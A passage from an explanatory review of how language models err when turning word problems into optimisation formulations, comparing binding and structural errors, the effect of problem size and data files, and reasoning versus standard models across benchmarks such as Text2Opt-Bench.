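| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52 | 1 | 48 | 3 | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 125 | 4 | 89 | 32 | 71.2% |
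| GPT-5-Nano | 126 | 3 | 96 | 27 | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 215 | 32 | 135 | 48 | 62.8% |

(The o4-mini row leaves five failures unexplained.)

The last column would be misleading on its own because it gives binding errors as a share of failures, not of all answers. That share is about the same for Qwen2.5-7B (63%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (64%), but the small Qwen model makes binding errors in 54 of every 100 answers and Opus in about six. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the highest share because it makes hardly any other kind of mistake, but it makes only half as many binding errors as GPT-5-Nano.

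The table also gives a rough picture of change over time. Binding errors fell from 89 with Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, to 16 with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Their share of failures fell only from 71% to 64%, so the newer model's failures are still mostly binding errors, but there are far fewer failures overall.

Structural errors almost disappear in the stronger models, and the six best made only two in a combined 1,488 answers. A missing constraint would normally count as structural because it changes the number of constraints, so strong models rarely omit a stated constraint on these problems. This matches the expert studies, which found more incorrect constraints than missing ones, and suggests that the gap widens as models improve.

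But the category of binding errors is broader than its name suggests. An answer with a reversed inequality or with "minimise" in place of "maximise" has the right number of variables and constraints, so the program classifies it as a binding error. It does the same with an answer that omits one constraint and invents another. The counts can also miss an omitted constraint. Solver code can set the limit of 40 chairs as a bound on the variable y, and Gurobi does not count such bounds as constraints. If the language model omits the bound, both counts still match, and any wrong value that results will look like the effect of a wrong coefficient.

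The problems also make structural errors less likely because their descriptions state every constraint. In the reservoir and fertiliser examples, the models left out rules that the text didn't state. The low number of structural errors therefore doesn't show that strong models would add such rules.

On 50 vehicle-routing problems with delivery times in Text2Opt-Bench, GPT-5 solved 70%, Opus 4.6 38%, DeepSeek-V3.2 22% and GPT-5-Nano 2%. Gao and colleagues attribute failures on the structurally hard problems to mistakes such as badly written constraints against separate loops in a route. They did not use their program to sort these failures, because a correct routing formulation can have more or fewer constraints than the reference. It is unknown how many answers omitted these constraints rather than stating them wrongly.

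### Smaller errors are harder to notice

As models improve, their wrong answers can also come closer to the right value. GPT-5 made one such error on a problem with 12 variables and 13 constraints. Its formulation was correct except that one constraint contained an extra term, 3.16 times a variable, that belonged in another. This changed the optimal value from 581.41 to 580.06, or about 0.2%.

Gao and colleagues found that all of Opus 4.6's binding errors left the optimal value within 5% of the correct one. For GPT-5, the figure was 87%, and the median difference was 1.5%. Few users would question a profit that is 1.5% off, even if the plan that produces it violates a constraint.

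A benchmark can normally catch these errors because it includes the correct optimal value. Gao and colleagues argue that random decimal coefficients also make it very unlikely that a wrong formulation will match that value by accident. This argument is less convincing when a missing constraint has no effect on the best plan, because omitting it leaves the value unchanged whatever the coefficients are. Gao and colleagues therefore compared the 1,524 answers that passed with the reference formulations. They used a program to show that 93% were the same or equivalent, then inspected the rest by hand and found no truly different formulation.

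Li and colleagues, by contrast, found errors in 12% of the matching answers they reviewed. Part of the difference may be because Gao and colleagues used problems with a simpler structure. The checks also differed. Gao and colleagues list the objective, bounds, coefficients, limits and directions of the constraints as the parts they compared, but not whether a variable is integer or continuous. They could therefore have missed a wrong type that didn't change the optimum, and variable errors were the most common kind in Li and colleagues' review.

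### More numbers in the same formulation

Text2Opt-Bench can also enlarge a problem without changing its structure. Shipping goods from 50 warehouses requires the same kinds of constraint as shipping from five, but the language model has to read many more numbers. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5 and its smaller version, GPT-5-Nano, 50 small and 50 large problems of three types. Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads.

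| Problem type | Average length, small and large | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 1,400 and 23,000 tokens | 100% to 90% | 100% to 32% |
| Transport with cost and emissions | 3,600 and 35,000 | 70% to 48% | 60% to 0% |
| Staffing with queues | 5,400 and 34,000 | 80% to 66% | 56% to 0% |

Both models solved every small transport problem, so they could formulate that type correctly. GPT-5-Nano's fall to 32% on the large ones must therefore come from the amount of data. On the other two types, both models already failed on many of the small problems, so the size of the large ones is a second difficulty.

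Even a low error rate per number makes a mistake likely in a large problem. If a model copies each number correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it copies every number correctly in 87% of attempts at a problem with 14 numbers, and in 37% of attempts at one with 100. A larger model that halved the error rate per number would raise the second figure to 61%, but its success rate would fall back to 37% on a problem with 200 numbers.

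To test this explanation, Gao and colleagues moved the numbers into a separate file. The model received a description of the problem and of the file's contents, and wrote code that loaded the numbers instead of copying them. On 150 problems about staffing, uncertain transport costs and project scheduling, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 65.3% for GPT-5-Nano, from 48.7% to 69.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 83.3% to 100% for Opus 4.6. Adding irrelevant text to restore the prompt's original length made no significant difference, so copying numbers was a larger problem than reading a long prompt.

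The file's field names may also have helped by showing the model which quantities matter. A field for the maximum number of violations per destination, for example, strongly suggests that the formulation needs such a limit. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better structure.

A further test supports this suspicion. GPT-5-Nano had to build the file itself from the description and then write the code. Its accuracy on 100 problems was 31%, compared with 47% with a single prompt and 78% with a correct file. In some of the failures the team inspected, the model had left out whole fields, including the maximum number of violations and the capacity for emergency shipments. Code that relies on such a file cannot include the corresponding limits, so an error in reading the data becomes a constraint omission. In others, the model entered "90% confidence" as 90 instead of 0.9, or used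 field names that did not match those in the code. Gao and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurred.

They also offer weaker evidence from a task unrelated to optimisation, finding values hidden in long essays. When Qwen2.5 models had to find several values at once, their scores fell from over 90% to zero as the text grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute this to small error rates adding up, but the number of values only doubled, from about four to eight. At a constant error rate, a score of 90% would fall only to 81%. The test also limited each answer to 128 tokens, which is probably too few for eight of these long strings of letters and digits, so the limit alone could explain the zero.

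*OR-LLM-Bench*, a related benchmark by the same team (Gao, Ge and colleagues), describes an "effective context limit" beyond which frontier models abruptly lose track of which variables belong in which constraints, even though the text is much shorter than the maximum they accept. On one task, the limit for GPT-5 nano was about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words), and its performance dropped by more than 50%. The limit depends on the task. In Text2Opt-Bench, where tables hold most of the data, the same model solved 56% of staffing problems that averaged 5,400 tokens.

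Chen and colleagues report a more favourable result, in which GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept most of their accuracy as the problems grew, provided that the models wrote code for a solver. The two findings are compatible, because the problems in *OPT-Engine* have up to about 40 variables, by Gao and colleagues' count, whereas those in Text2Opt-Bench can have more than 1,000.

The two teams also name different bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues changed the wording, objective or constraints of a problem and concluded that formulating constraints was the main difficulty. Gao and colleagues identify binding as the main difficulty. But most of the numbers in an optimisation problem are in its constraints, so a wrong wood coefficient could count as either kind of error. A drop in accuracy after a change to the constraints could also mean either that the model left the new constraint out or that it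 wrote it incorrectly.

### Reasoning models and accuracy

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow the closest comparison between a standard model and a reasoning model, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. Liu and colleagues list the accuracies below. They took the first six rows from other papers and measured the last on their own set of 69 problems.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
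|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 95.9% | 82.4% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| OptiBench (ReSocratic) | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| OptMATH-Bench | 44.0% | 40.4% |
| IndustryOR | 37.0% | 45.0% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 50.2% | 67.9% |
| MIND-Bench | 66.7% | 75.4% |

R1, the reasoning model, does worse than V3 on four sets, including the easiest, and better on three. Their averages over the first six sets are almost equal, at 64.5% for V3 and 64.9% for R1. The paper prints R1's average as 61.9%, which does not match the scores in R1's row. OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, shows a similar pattern against the older GPT-4, scoring lower on NL4Opt (69.4% against 89.0%) but higher on OptMATH-Bench (44.0% against 16.6%). However, o3 and GPT-4 differ in much more than reasoning.

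The scoring may partly explain why a model able to solve harder problems fails on more of the easy ones. Many of the older problems do not say whether a quantity must be a whole number, and a reasoning model that considers the question carefully may choose the interpretation that the benchmark rejects. MIND-Bench has no such ambiguity, according to Liu and colleagues, and R1 is ahead there, but by only six problems. The accuracies alone cannot confirm this explanation. An expert would have to read R1's failures on NL4Opt and count how many differ from the reference only in the type of a variable.

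Yang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reasoning models on 457 problems that they had checked and corrected. They compared o3 and R1 with three standard models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, using both a plain prompt and ORThought. With the plain prompt, the reasoning models did much better than the small GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek-V3, which scored 58.4% and 58.8%.

ORThought closed most of that gap. It raised GPT-4.1-nano by 15.9 points and DeepSeek-V3 by 12.3, bringing both to more than 90% of the level the reasoning models reached with a plain prompt. GPT-4.1 gained only 3.6 points and R1 about three. Yang and colleagues think reasoning models already break problems down the way ORThought's instructions describe, so the instructions add little. A standard model with good instructions can therefore come close to a reasoning model at a lower cost. But most of the test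 problems are small, so the result may not hold for large ones.

Yang and colleagues counted missing, incorrect and spurious elements only for the methods they tested with GPT-4.1-nano. Their comparison of reasoning models includes only success rates, so it doesn't show whether reasoning reduces omissions.

### Reasoning models and the kinds of error

Gao and colleagues conclude that reasoning does not solve the binding problem, because DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do no better overall than standard models. Their conclusion is weakened because they group GPT-5 with the frontier models rather than the reasoning models, although it also normally reasons before answering.

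The breakdown of failures is also evidence against it. On the resource-allocation problems, R1 made 29 binding errors and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 48, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. R1 still failed almost as often overall, 48 times against 52, because 18 of its programs crashed, compared with three of V3.2's. Some of the crashed programs may also contain wrong numbers, but if they do so at the same rate as the others, they would add only about two binding errors. R1 therefore seems to place numbers more reliably than V3.2 but to write less reliable code. V3.2 is the later model, so reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

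Models with nearly equal averages can also differ widely on particular types of problem. Over the 11 structured types in Text2Opt-Bench, R1 solved 72.9% of problems and V3.2 solved 72.0%. R1 did better on transport under uncertainty (60% against 18%) and vehicle routing (34% against 22%), but worse on project scheduling (34% against 62%) and disaster response (78% against 90%). Gao and colleagues consider transport under uncertainty and vehicle routing structurally difficult, so reasoning may help most with problems of that kind. With 50 problems of each type, the difference on routing could be due to chance, but the differences on transport under uncertainty and project scheduling are too large for that.

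Prompting a model to reason more is different from training it to do so. On the 248 resource-allocation problems, GPT-5-Nano scored 49.2% with the basic prompt and 50.0%, or two more correct answers, both when told to reason further and when it revised its first answer. Explicit warnings about mistakes lowered the score to 45.7%, and a worked example lowered it to 44.4%.

When Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 work out the optimal value step by step in words, without a solver, accuracy fell sharply as the problems grew. Calculation tools helped with the arithmetic, but the models still violated constraints that apply to the whole plan. A formulation avoids this error if the constraint is written correctly, because the solver then enforces it throughout.

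R1's mistakes also seem to vary more from one attempt to the next. Gao and colleagues ran each model five times on the structured problems and took the most common answer. This raised R1's accuracy from 72.9% to 78.4% but lowered V3.2's from 72.0% to 69.6%. R1 gave at least one correct answer in five attempts on 93.6% of the problems, and V3.2 did so on 89.1%. Rerunning a model and comparing the values may therefore expose more errors in R1's answers than in V3.2's, although with either model this check would miss an omission that recurs in every attempt.
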